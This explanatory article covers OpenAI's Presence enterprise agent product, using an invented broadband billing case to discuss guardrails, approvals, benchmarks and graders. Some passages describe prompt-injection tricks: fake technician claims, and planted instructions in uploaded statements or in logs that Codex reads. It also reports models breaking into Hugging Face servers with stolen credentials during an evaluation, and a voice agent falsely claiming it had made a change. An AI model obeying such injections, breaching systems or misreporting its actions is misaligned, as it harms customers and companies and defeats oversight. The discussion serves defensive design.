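# OpenAI Presence: the enterprise AI agent product launched in July 2026

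## What OpenAI released in July 2026

OpenAI Presence is a product that large companies use to run AI agents on the phone or in a chat window. An AI agent is a language model that can answer questions and take steps in other software, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. OpenAI launched Presence on 22 July 2026. Companies apply through their OpenAI account team and cannot sign up online. If OpenAI accepts them, engineers from OpenAI or a selected consulting firm build the agent, connect it to the customer's systems and test it before real users interact with it.

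A Presence agent is an AI agent that a company builds and runs with Presence to do one job. OpenAI's launch announcement (2026) gives the examples of resolving billing issues, supporting insurance claims and dealing with employees' IT requests. Each agent has scoped access, meaning it can reach only the knowledge and systems its job requires.

### How an agent differs from a phone menu and a chatbot

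Suppose an employee has bought a new phone, no longer receives login codes and calls the company's IT help desk. A scripted phone menu offers fixed options ("for passwords, press 2"), and a caller whose problem fits none of them waits for a person or hears the menu again. A chatbot that only answers questions handles the caller's own words better and can explain how to register a new phone. The employee still has to register it, and may be unable to if the registration page asks for a login code. An agent can check who is calling, find the account and register the phone.

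It does this through tool calls. A language model produces only text, so to act it writes a structured request that names a function and fills in the details, such as "register new phone" and an employee number. Ordinary software outside the model receives the request, runs the function if the agent has permission to use it, and returns the result as text. The model then uses that result to choose the next step. One phone conversation may need several rounds of this. Because the model never accesses the company's database directly, the company can use the software between them to make a function unavailable or hold a request until a person approves it.

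The extra ability means a mistake can do more harm. A bad phone menu wastes the caller's time, and a chatbot's error leaves the caller with false information, but an agent that misjudges the same call may give a stranger access to an employee's account. Most of what OpenAI sells as Presence is meant to make such mistakes rarer or to catch them.

### The terms, with the help desk as an example

An approved action is something the company allows the agent to do in company systems, either alone or after a person consents. For example, the IT department might let the agent register a new phone by itself but require a manager's approval before it grants administrator rights.

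A guardrail is a check that can intervene when a conversation or an action goes outside the limits the company has set. If a caller fails the identity check and the agent tries to register the phone anyway, a guardrail should stop it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that limits which product databases an agent may use to answer sales questions. That is closer to scoped access, but OpenAI's help article also groups guardrails with permissions and approval steps as the things that "define what the agent can do". The article does not explain how a guardrail works internally. It could be a fixed rule in the software that runs the tool calls, a second model that monitors the first, or an instruction to the agent. Buyers have reason to ask which, because a model can fail to follow an instruction, whereas a fixed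 rule applies whatever the model writes.

Escalation, or a handoff, means passing a case from the agent to a person or to another support path. For example, a caller who mentions that someone else seems to be reading their email should probably go to the security team, even if the original request was simple. OpenAI says the receiving team can get "structured context" along with the case.

Simulations and graders are used mainly for testing. A simulation is a staged conversation that the company uses to test an agent before real users meet it. For example, a pretend caller might know an employee's number but give the wrong date of birth. According to SiliconANGLE, Presence itself generates edge cases, which are requests that an agent will rarely meet. A grader is a program, often a language model, that scores the result. OpenAI says its simulations and graders check whether the agent reached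 the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and escalated when it should have. An agent that registers the phone in the example call fails, even if it was polite.

The session log stores a live conversation and the actions the agent took in it. OpenAI calls these two parts "session records" and "action histories". Both are necessary because a transcript may show the agent telling a caller that the new phone is ready, but only the action history shows whether the agent registered the phone.

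### The parts of the product

OpenAI lists six components in its announcement:

- policies and standard operating procedures, which are the company's rules and its written step-by-step instructions for a task;
- guardrails;
- approved actions;
- simulations;
- evaluation tools, which include the graders;
- an improvement process that uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

After an agent launches, Codex analyzes its live sessions, escalations and other signs of quality, and proposes changes. Staff at the company can test each proposal against the current version and decide whether to release it. SiliconANGLE mentions that a software company could also use its support agent's records to find and fix the technical faults that users run into most.

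A given customer may not get everything on the list in the same form. OpenAI's help article qualifies its own list of controls with the phrase "depending on the deployment", and the company confirms exact capabilities and integrations only after engineers have studied the customer's systems.

Presence works over voice and chat. A company can use the same elements in both, such as policies, evaluations and escalation rules, and vary others by channel or task. How the agent connects to an existing call centre, routes calls and confirms a caller's identity depends on the deployment.

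### What OpenAI says it is for

OpenAI describes six uses for Presence on the product page. For nearly all of them, it names the work the agent should leave to people.

| Use | What the agent does | What goes to people |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Resolves common requests by voice and chat under the company's procedures and policies | Complex cases |
| Demand generation | Responds to prospective buyers, judges how promising they are and adds what it learns to the sales records | The best opportunities |
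| Claims | Guides a customer from the first report to a resolution, collects information, applies the claims policy and updates systems | Complex or higher-risk cases |
| Human resources | Answers questions on leave, benefits, payroll and expenses, resolves cases and guides new employees through their first steps | OpenAI names nothing |
| IT help desk | Handles password resets, account access and problems with software and devices under the security policy | Complex issues |
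| Procurement | Takes new suppliers and purchase-order requests from intake to approval under the procurement policy | Exceptions |

These are mostly routine jobs with a clear end, which fits SiliconANGLE's description of Presence as a tool for "relatively narrow tasks". But OpenAI also refers to "high-risk internal workflows" in its announcement and "high-volume, high-stakes workflows" in its help article. The two descriptions are compatible if the stakes come from thousands of small decisions about money and accounts, while staff handle the hard cases. OpenAI does not define "high-risk", however, or say whether the agent or a person gives final approval in procurement.

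It is even less clear which kinds of sales work Presence supports. The announcement lists "outbound sales", in which the seller makes the first contact, as something Presence supports today, but the product page covers only inbound prospects, who have contacted the company themselves. Calling strangers and answering enquiries are different jobs, with different consent rules in many countries, so a buyer interested in outbound sales would have to confirm with OpenAI that Presence supports it.

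### The problem of reliability

In its case for the product, OpenAI argues that companies no longer need proof that agents can work. It says the difficulty is "making them reliable enough to do high-value work in production", meaning in live service to real users. An agent must also keep up as products, policies and users' behaviour change. Kobsik (2026), in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses*, likewise calls reliable work in real business settings "still a messy problem".

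An agent can do impressively well in a trial of twenty calls and still be unfit for the phone line. The help-desk call has about five steps: understand the request, verify the caller, find the account, apply the security policy, and register the phone. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors at different steps are independent. It would then get all five right in 0.98⁵ of calls, or about 90%. At 10,000 calls a month, about 960 would contain an error. To reduce that to about 100, the agent would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real errors tend to cluster in difficult calls, but the general point holds.

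A stronger model only partly helps with this. Someone still has to supply the company's refund limit and its rule for verifying callers, and OpenAI warns that an agent does not become ready for production "simply by ingesting documents". SiliconANGLE noted that the best of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the family behind Codex at the launch, had set a record on OSWorld, a benchmark of multistep computer tasks. The record is evidence of general skill with software, but OSWorld does not test whether an agent can handle impatient callers or follow a company policy that forbids the quickest solution.

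Outsiders can't easily judge how far Presence solves the problem. OpenAI calls the product "proven" and "battle-tested", and reports that it resolves 75% of inbound issues on OpenAI's own support line without human assistance. Among the outside companies in the announcement, BBVA and IAG were "exploring" uses and SoftBank was "testing" conversations, which suggests trials. At the launch, OpenAI didn't say how often a Presence agent takes a wrong action, which is the figure the help-desk caller's employer would most need.

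### What each contract settles

OpenAI publishes no standard specification for Presence. According to its help article, the exact features, models, channels, capacity, data handling, price and service commitments vary by deployment.

OpenAI says only that Presence uses OpenAI's own models. A configuration may combine a model for real-time conversation with deeper reasoning or tool calls, and it may change as the job changes. A customer therefore cannot assume, without testing again, that an agent performs like the one on OpenAI's phone line or as its own agent did six months earlier.

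The data terms cover what the agent can see, what goes into the session log, how the system removes or masks sensitive details, where the data is stored, how long it is kept and who can access it. These terms may determine whether a bank or an insurer goes ahead with the project. OpenAI says in the announcement that "generalized insights from every deployment" inform its research and improve the product for all customers. That statement is worth a lawyer's review because OpenAI does not explain there what makes an insight generalized, or whether a customer can decline to contribute.

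Presence has no public price. OpenAI negotiates the subscription for each deployment, according to a Register report cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI Presence targets stickier revenues as AI firms release lower-cost models*. EMARKETER sees the product as a response to AI models becoming cheaper and more interchangeable, which gives OpenAI a motive to sell a service that is harder to replace. OpenAI may also offer Presence customers another way to pay. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support interaction. OpenAI's help article on Presence does not mention that option. Under such a contract, the bill would depend on how a completed task is defined.

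OpenAI has published no service commitments for Presence as a whole. These typically cover how much of the time a system will be available and how quickly the supplier will respond to a fault.

### Who can buy it, as of December 2026

OpenAI sells Presence under what it calls "limited general availability". General availability ordinarily means that a product has left its trial phase and that any customer can buy it. Here, "limited" means that OpenAI has released Presence but sells it only to customers it accepts. OpenAI says it considers how well the customer's task suits the product, how ready the customer is to install it, and whether enough people are free to do the installation. A suitable and well-prepared company may therefore still have to wait for installers. OpenAI sets no public minimum for company size or call volume.

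Companies that want to build their own voice agent can still buy access to OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their software send requests to the models. They then have to supply their own policies, tests and controls.

On 7 September 2026, OpenAI still described Presence on the product's site as limited to eligible enterprise customers and "not yet available as a self-serve product". News coverage from then until early December contains no report of a self-serve version or wider sale, so the launch terms probably still apply.

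## A billing dispute: what the agent may do and when a person takes over

In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives the example of a customer with a billing issue. The Presence agent works out what the customer is asking for, verifies the customer, looks up the account, applies company policy and takes an approved action. The company using Presence chooses which actions the agent may take alone, which ones need a person's consent first and which cases go to staff.

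Suppose a broadband company runs Presence on its billing line, and a customer named Ana Ruiz calls to say, "You charged me twice in June." The company, Ruiz and every figure in her case are invented.

### The call, step by step

At first the agent has only Ruiz's words and perhaps the number she is calling from, and it can't access any account. The company may have taken one payment twice or billed June and July together, or her bank may be showing a temporary hold that will soon disappear. The agent asks a question or two to find out which. The company has already decided which requests this agent handles, and ordering a faster line isn't one of them, so the agent would transfer Ruiz if she asked for that.

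Then the agent checks who she is. In a careful design, a verification service texts a one-time code to the phone number on the account. The agent passes on whatever Ruiz reads out and gets back only "match" or "no match". Since the agent never has the correct code, no caller can talk it into revealing the code. A match gives the agent access only to Ruiz's account. Real Presence agents may do this differently.

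The agent can now read the invoices, payments and earlier refunds it needs for a billing dispute, but it still can't change anything. It doesn't need Ruiz's full card number or browsing history, so scoped access should exclude both. The records show two payments of $38 on 3 June against a single invoice.

Next the agent applies the refund policy, which the billing department wrote. Its rules include refunding a duplicate payment in full and waiving a late fee once a year. This step requires most of the judgement in the call, because the agent has to match a customer's disorganized explanation to a written rule.

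The agent changes nothing until the last step, when it either asks the billing system to refund $38 to the card Ruiz paid with or passes the case to a person. OpenAI says an agent can escalate "when a policy, risk, or workflow requires human judgment", which leaves the company using the agent to write the specific rules.

### Three classes of action

The broadband company might sort the agent's possible actions like this:

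| Class (invented example) | Actions | Who decides in each case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Send a copy of a bill; refund up to $50 per account per month | The agent, under the refund policy |
| With approval | Refund more than $50; waive a cancellation fee | A billing supervisor, before any money moves |
| Person only | Suspected fraud; a change to the bank account that receives refunds | Fraud or account staff; the agent has no tool for these |

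Ruiz's $38 falls in the first class. The agent makes the refund, tells her when to expect it and ends the call.

Now suppose Ruiz returned a rented modem in January and the company kept charging her $38 a month for it until May, so she is owed $190. The agent prepares the refund, but the billing system holds it until a supervisor reviews the five charges and the record of the modem's return. Ruiz can wait on the line or get a text message later. The agent should tell her that the refund is awaiting approval, because promising her $190 would pressure the supervisor to approve it.

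In a third version, the second $38 is for a broadband line at an address Ruiz has never heard of. Someone may have opened it in her name. The $38 is under the agent's refund limit, but refunding it could close the complaint and leave the false account open, so the fraud rule has to take priority over the refund rule. The agent stops and transfers the call without reading out anything about the other address.

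OpenAI publishes no example of the "structured context" that the receiving team gets. For Ruiz's call, a useful version might contain:

- the caller's name, and the fact that she passed the one-time code check at 10:42;
- her complaint in her own words;
- the two charges, with links to the billing records;
- the actions the agent took: it read two invoices and made no refund;
- the rule that triggered the transfer: an order the customer doesn't recognise;
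- what the agent told her: a fraud specialist will take the call.

The list of actions should come from the software that ran them. If the agent writes it from memory, the list given to the fraud specialist may contain an error. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a test call in which a voice agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call.

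The law can also limit a company's choice of escalation rules. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses must try to connect a California customer stuck in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

The company can set the $50 limit in two ways. The first is to write it into the agent's instructions: "Do not refund more than $50 without approval." The model receives this with the rest of the policy and usually follows it. But it may apply the limit to each invoice separately, or issue a larger refund when a caller insists that a supervisor agreed to it yesterday.

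The company can instead enforce the limit in the billing system. The agent can still request a $190 refund, but the billing system checks the amount and returns an error if no supervisor's approval is attached, regardless of what the caller tells the agent.

An enforced limit needs to be worded as carefully as an instruction. If the system checks only the size of each refund, an agent could pay out $190 in four smaller refunds, so the table sets the limit per account per month. Software can only check what it can measure. It can compare $190 with $50, but it can't easily tell whether Ruiz returned the modem. The company therefore needs instructions to guide the agent's judgement and enforced limits to cap the cost when that judgement is wrong.

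Enforcement also depends on the software being sound. Fagan's *OpenAI Presence Pitches 'Trusted' AI Agents to Enterprises* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed, the day before it launched Presence, that two of its models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability during an internal evaluation to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced cyber safety restrictions, as CX Today's *OpenAI Launches Presence Amid AI Agent Safety Concerns* points out, so the incident is weak evidence of how a billing agent would ordinarily behave. But it shows that a capable model can get past an enforced limit if it can find a flaw or another system's password. A billing agent with four narrow tools and no general access to a computer has far fewer ways to look for either.

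OpenAI's documents on Presence describe both kinds of limit but don't always say which one applies. OpenAI's help article says that a Presence agent can "follow approved instructions", which is a limit the model has to apply. It also says that agents connect to business systems "with scoped permissions", which the connected system normally enforces. Approval steps could work either way. The billing system might hold the refund until a supervisor agrees, or the agent might only have instructions to ask first. OpenAI doesn't say which, or whether a money limit like the $50 would be set in Presence, in the customer's own system or in the agent's instructions.

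OpenAI is more specific about Codex. Its *Agent approvals & security* explains that on a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the limits on what Codex can touch, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A Presence customer could ask for the same explanation of Presence and then check it. An engineer can bypass the model, send the billing system a $51 refund request with the agent's credentials, and see whether it goes through. This test works only if the agent has its own account in the billing system, separate from any employee's. OpenAI's Frontier platform for managing many agents gives agents their own identities.

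### How reliably agents follow a policy

Tau-bench is the best-known family of public tests of whether customer service agents stay within the limits they are given. Sierra, which sells customer service agents and so competes with Presence, released the first version in 2024. In each task, one language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools, talks to the customer and makes changes in a mock database. A program then checks whether the database ended up as it should, and gives no credit for a pleasant conversation.

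Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated three of the tests into Japanese, repaired faulty tasks and ran recent models on each task three times. These are the average success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
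| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 81% and 87% on the English originals after the researchers corrected a scoring flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

These agents fail one retail conversation in six, but some of those failures are caused by the test, not by the agent breaking policy. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the English airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's brief didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could only guess. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. GLM-5.2 failed 63 of its 342 retail attempts in Japanese. The researchers had another model assign the blame, and it attributed 23 failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the scoring. By that count, the agent was at fault in about 7% of attempts.

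Other flaws have made agents look better than they are. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. In many of them, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) therefore separates tasks in which the agent must refuse from those in which it must act. A billing agent needs good scores on both, because one that never issues refunds would avoid overpaying but be useless to Ruiz.

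Checking only the final database can also miss a dangerous shortcut, because an agent that skips the security questions and then makes the correct refund leaves the same balance as one that asked them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds separate checks on tau-bench conversations to flag an agent that opens an account based on a name alone, refunds more than the customer paid or lets a customer manipulate it into bypassing a policy. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on a cleaned-up set of the airline tasks, also scores safety and consistency separately from accuracy. For a company choosing a billing agent, those scores matter more than the overall success rate, because a failed identity check can cost far more than an unresolved complaint.

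#### Getting it right every time

An average also doesn't show whether an agent handles the same request the same way each time. Tau-bench measures this with pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if three of four attempts succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 50%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

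The 43% assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent instead always succeeded at nine tasks out of ten and always failed at the tenth, its average and its pass^8 would both be 90%. The broadband company would find that agent much easier to manage, because staff could identify the kind of request it gets wrong and send those calls to a person. When every task is equally hard, two customers with the same double charge may get different answers, and there is no obvious group of calls to send to staff instead.

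Many AI papers report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which makes agents look better. It suits a programmer who can generate four solutions and keep the one that works, but Ruiz gets only one call. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports both measures for one to four attempts. Yano and colleagues ran three attempts per task but published only the average and its spread, so their results don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol got the same task right all three times.

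#### When the policy is hard to find

In the airline, retail and telecom tests, the agent is given the policy at the start. Real companies spread their rules across hundreds of documents, and in 2026 Sierra added a banking test in which the agent has to search 698 documents. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes one of the banking tasks, which is close to the third version of Ruiz's call. To resolve a disputed transaction, the agent may have to find the right dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order.

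When that test launched, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks. Even when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, it completed only 40%, so poor search explained only part of the problem. Scores have risen since then, and the best result in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December 2026 is 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. A company can make a Presence agent's job easier than the test by giving it one short billing policy, which is a practical reason to limit each agent to a single job.

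Artificial Analysis also tests office workflows without phone calls, and any guardrail violation reduces a task's score to zero. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 68.5%, which includes partial credit for unfinished work. It met every objective without a violation in 41.6% of the 657 workflows. The gap between the two figures comes from partly finished tasks, so a buyer can't use it to work out how often the model violated a guardrail.

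#### The same tasks by phone

Speech makes the agent's work harder, mainly at the identity check. Ray and colleagues, most of them at Sierra, turned 278 tau-bench tasks into simulated phone calls. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and American accents, and 26% to 38% when the researchers added background noise, interruptions and a wider range of accents. OpenAI's system fell from 49% to 35%.

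The researchers then examined 91 failed calls. Most often the agent got stuck at authentication because it misheard a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out letter by letter. Accents alone cut success on the retail tasks by 11 points for OpenAI's system and 18 for xAI's, but by only one for Google's. The callers' voices were synthetic, so these figures are rough. Still, verifying customers by spelled-out email address would probably turn some away because of how they speak, and a six-digit one-time code is easier to hear.

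Voice systems have improved quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score on the test rose from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model of April 2026. On a newer version of the test, Phonic 1.1 ranked first in December 2026 with 82.8%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which averages three trials for each system. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% when working with the Astra model, and the older GPT-Realtime-2.1, also from OpenAI, scored 45.7%.

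Much of the difference between the two OpenAI systems may come from their design. GPT-Live-1 talks to the caller and hands the reasoning and tool calls to a second model. It also ran with extra instructions and a somewhat different simulated caller, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. A Presence agent may divide the work in a similar way, but OpenAI doesn't name the models. The 74.5% is unrelated to the 75% of issues that OpenAI says Presence resolves on its own support line. Passing a call to a person lowers that resolution rate even when it is the right decision, but it counts as a success in the voice test if the policy requires it.

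These tests used made-up companies and simulated customers, and none tested Presence itself. They suggest a written instruction alone is too weak a safeguard for a $190 refund. Even a strong model gets some ordinary cases wrong, and most of the simulated customers weren't trying to cheat.

### When someone tries to mislead the agent

Some real customers will try prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the company's policy, the caller's words and the contents of any document it opens as one stream of text. Software can label the parts, and developers train models to give the company's instructions priority, but the model still has to determine which text to follow.

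The attacker may be the person in the conversation, who might claim to be a technician testing the refund system. The attack may also be hidden in something the agent reads. For example, a customer could upload a bank statement containing an instruction to treat the refund as already approved. An honest customer might also forward a document without knowing that someone else had planted such an instruction in it.

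Narrow access limits what the attacker can gain, even if the trick works every time. If the broadband company's agent can see only the verified caller's account, it can't reveal anyone else's bills. If the billing system sends refunds only to the card that made the payment, up to $50 per account per month, that is the most the attacker can get. An agent with the same instructions but full access to the billing system could reveal every customer's data in one conversation. CX Today also argues for restricting system access as agents begin to authenticate customers and act on their accounts.

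A trick that wins a $50 refund on one call will probably work on others, and repeating it across 1,000 accounts would cost the company $50,000. A daily cap on the agent's total refunds, say $5,000, would stop the losses early and alert staff that something is wrong. When setting the cap, the company would have to allow for a real billing error, which could produce hundreds of legitimate refunds at once.

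### How carefully people approve

The $190 refund is safe only if the supervisor checks it. Suppose 300 such requests arrive each day and 2% of them are wrong. The supervisor sees six bad requests among 294 good ones, and after a morning of correct refunds may be tempted to click "approve" without opening the records. If the supervisor misses half of the bad requests, three wrong refunds go out every day with a person's approval.

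If the supervisor's screen shows only the agent's summary ("customer returned modem in January, $190 due"), whatever misled the agent will probably mislead the supervisor too. A better screen shows the five charges and the warehouse's record of the modem next to the request, so the supervisor can check the agent's claim directly.

There is little public evidence on how well this works for customer service agents. OpenAI's launch announcement, help article and product page for Presence give no figures on how often staff reject an agent's request, how long they spend on each one or how many errors they catch. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents that customers set up themselves in ChatGPT, lists controls over which changes an agent can make, along with the option for agents to ask for approval when needed. It does not show how carefully people use that approval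 step.

An OpenAI customer such as the broadband company could collect the evidence itself. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex can export a log of each approval decision and the result of the action. If a Presence deployment records the same things, the company can see which supervisors approve everything within three seconds. It can also mix in a few requests that it knows are wrong, with payment switched off, and count how many the supervisors approve.

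The results would help the company decide whether $50 is the right limit. A lower limit sends more refunds to the supervisor, who then has less time for each. If most requests between $50 and $100 are simple duplicate charges, the company may lose less money by letting the agent handle them alone, so that the supervisor has time to read the larger ones properly.

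## A new refund policy: testing changes and learning from session logs

One screenshot in OpenAI's launch announcement shows simulation results for "a new annual refund policy". OpenAI doesn't describe the policy, so this example uses an invented policy and invented figures for Ana Ruiz's broadband company. The company also sells a year of service for $456, paid in advance. Customers who cancelled after the first 30 days used to get nothing back. From 1 September the company refunds unused months at $38 each, and the billing department adds a line to the Presence agent's instructions: "Refund unused months on annual plans."

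The new line doesn't cover partial months. A customer who cancels after seven months and ten days has four full months and part of a fifth left, and the agent can't tell whether the partial month counts.

### Finding the gap

In September, 500 customers ask the agent to cancel an annual plan. It finishes 200 of those calls and hands 300 to staff. (A supervisor still approves any refund above $50, and the company counts those calls as finished by the agent.)

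OpenAI says that companies can use live sessions, escalations and "quality signals" to see where their agents need attention. One such signal, according to SiliconANGLE, is how often the agent passes requests to a person. OpenAI doesn't list the others, but they may resemble the checks it described in an account of its own support operation, published ten months before Presence (OpenAI, 2025). Support staff flagged strong and weak conversations to turn into tests, and OpenAI used classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to check replies for tone, correctness and adherence to policy.

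Handoffs reveal only the problems that make the agent give up. If the agent had rounded up to five months, it would have handed over fewer calls, the customers would have been happy, and the company would have lost up to $38 each time. To catch such errors, the company has to check some sessions that seem to have gone well.

### What Codex proposes

Codex accesses this material through a Presence plugin. OpenAI says Codex investigates the signals and suggests updates, but it doesn't say exactly what the plugin lets Codex read or change.

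A good investigation would separate the 300 handoffs by cause. Perhaps 225 calls stopped at the part month, which a clearer instruction would fix. Another 50 came from customers who bought their plan through a shop, whose bills the agent can't see. Those customers need either a new connection to the shop's records or a person. The last 25 callers were arguing with a former partner over who owned the account, and the agent was right to transfer them. An update that eliminated all 300 handoffs would therefore be worse than one that eliminated only the first 225.

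Codex might propose this replacement: "Refund $38 for each full month left. Do not refund part months." A reviewer can check that against the policy in a few seconds. Suppose Codex also suggests raising the agent's $50 limit because supervisors approved every annual refund. That would let the agent issue larger refunds without approval, so whoever is responsible for the limit should decide on that change separately. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex can propose changes to permissions as well as instructions.

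The logs also contain whatever customers said or uploaded. Someone could plant a sentence such as "the refund limit is now $500" in a chat, hoping Codex will treat it as company policy. The reviewer should be able to trace each proposed rule to a document the company wrote.

### Testing the update against the live version

The company now runs the same simulations on the live version and on the updated one. OpenAI says graders check four things: the outcome, policy, tool use and escalation. For the customer with four full months left, the checks might look like this:

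| Check | What the agent must do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | End the plan and refund $152 | A program reads the test billing system |
| Policy | Verify the customer and explain correctly why the part month doesn't count | A program confirms the identity check; a language model reads the explanation |
| Tool use | Look up the plan before requesting a refund, and request it once | A program reads the action history |
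| Escalation | Get a supervisor's approval for the $152, and keep the call | A program reads the approvals and transfers |

The set should also include customers who are not entitled to a refund, such as someone on a monthly plan who has heard about the new policy. It should include older cases too, such as Ruiz's double charge, because a new instruction can unintentionally change how the agent handles other requests.

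Suppose the company runs 300 simulations on each version. Both versions pass 240, the update alone passes another 40, the live version alone passes 12, and both fail 8. The update therefore passes 280 and the live version 252. Staff should read the 12 cases that the update broke before they look at the totals. If all 12 involve monthly customers who now wrongly get refunds, the update needs another sentence to cover them.

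#### What 300 clean simulations prove

Suppose Codex fixes those faults and the next version passes 300 new simulations without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If attempts are independent, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300, or about 5%. Because 5% is the usual threshold for ruling a possibility out, the test rules out failure rates above about 1% but not lower ones.

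A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. After n attempts with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 simulations that is 1%, or up to five wrong results among the company's 500 annual-plan calls each month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 simulations without a failure.

Even the 1% limit is optimistic. If the 300 simulations are 30 situations repeated ten times each, they provide less evidence than 300 different ones. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 2%. The calculation also assumes that simulated customers behave like real ones.

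### How far to trust a language model as a grader

Researchers usually test a grader by asking people to judge the same sessions. The share of matching verdicts can mislead, because if 95% of sessions are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the grader that passes everything gets 0.

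Graders do well when they have specific criteria. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compared a grader with human judgments on 941 decisions about an AI agent's work and found 96% agreement, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the same grader disagreed on 3.3% of the decisions, almost as often as either disagreed with the human. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave the grader a written list of subgoals for each task and took a majority vote over several runs. Kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, but the paper counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which makes the grader look better.

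Judging how an agent reached a result appears harder than judging the result itself. In *LiveMCP-101* (2025), human experts and a grader assessed six models, and their agreement (kappa) was above 0.85 for final results but above 0.78 for the steps taken. For a refund, those steps include checking the customer's identity.

Agreement also falls when the criteria leave room for opinion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had a model grade the reasoning of AI agents planning scientific experiments. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the grader's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.59 and 0.72, and the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.65. The grader agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but none of these correlations is high. A grader will score whether an agent refunded $152 more dependably than whether it was helpful.

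*BabelJudge* (2026) describes errors specific to the grading of agents. A grader may prefer a longer session even if the extra steps add nothing, overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or miss a wrong value in a tool call. To test for these errors, the researchers damage a correct session in one of nine ways, so they know which version is better. The broadband company could do the same by changing a refund from $152 to $190 in a correct session and checking whether the grader notices.

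It could also copy the method of *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), in which three experts judged 100 sessions without seeing the grader's verdicts. The experts had the same information as the grader, so a disagreement couldn't come from one side knowing more.

An accurate grader can still give a poor estimate of rare failures. Suppose a grader correctly classifies 96% of both good and bad sessions, and 20 of 1,000 sessions break the refund policy. It flags 19 of the 20, but also 39 of the 980 good sessions, so two-thirds of the flagged sessions are actually good. Staff can easily read 58 flagged sessions, which makes the grader a useful filter. But if an update halves the true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the share of flagged sessions falls only from 5.8% to 4.9%, and the company could miss a large improvement.

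### How far to trust a simulated customer

The customer in a simulation is usually a second language model with a short brief, such as "You bought an annual plan in February and want your money back." This simulated customer can spoil the test by being too helpful. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores the simulated customer separately from the agent in tau-bench tasks, gives the example of a customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks. The task then no longer tests whether the agent gathers the information, as it was meant to.

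*UserProxyBench* found that the simulated customers' most common failure was barely visible in the agents' scores, so a company that looks only at pass rates would probably miss it. In the refund case, a simulated customer who says "I have four full months left" does the calculation that the agent should be doing.

*UserProxyBench* measures whether the simulated customer follows its brief, not whether it behaves like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested realism by putting real people in the customer's place in tau-bench's airline and retail tasks, with the same agent and scoring, and measuring how their behaviour differed from the simulations. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also used tau-bench, concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. *UserProxyBench* also cites earlier research which found that changing the simulator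 can change an agent's measured performance.

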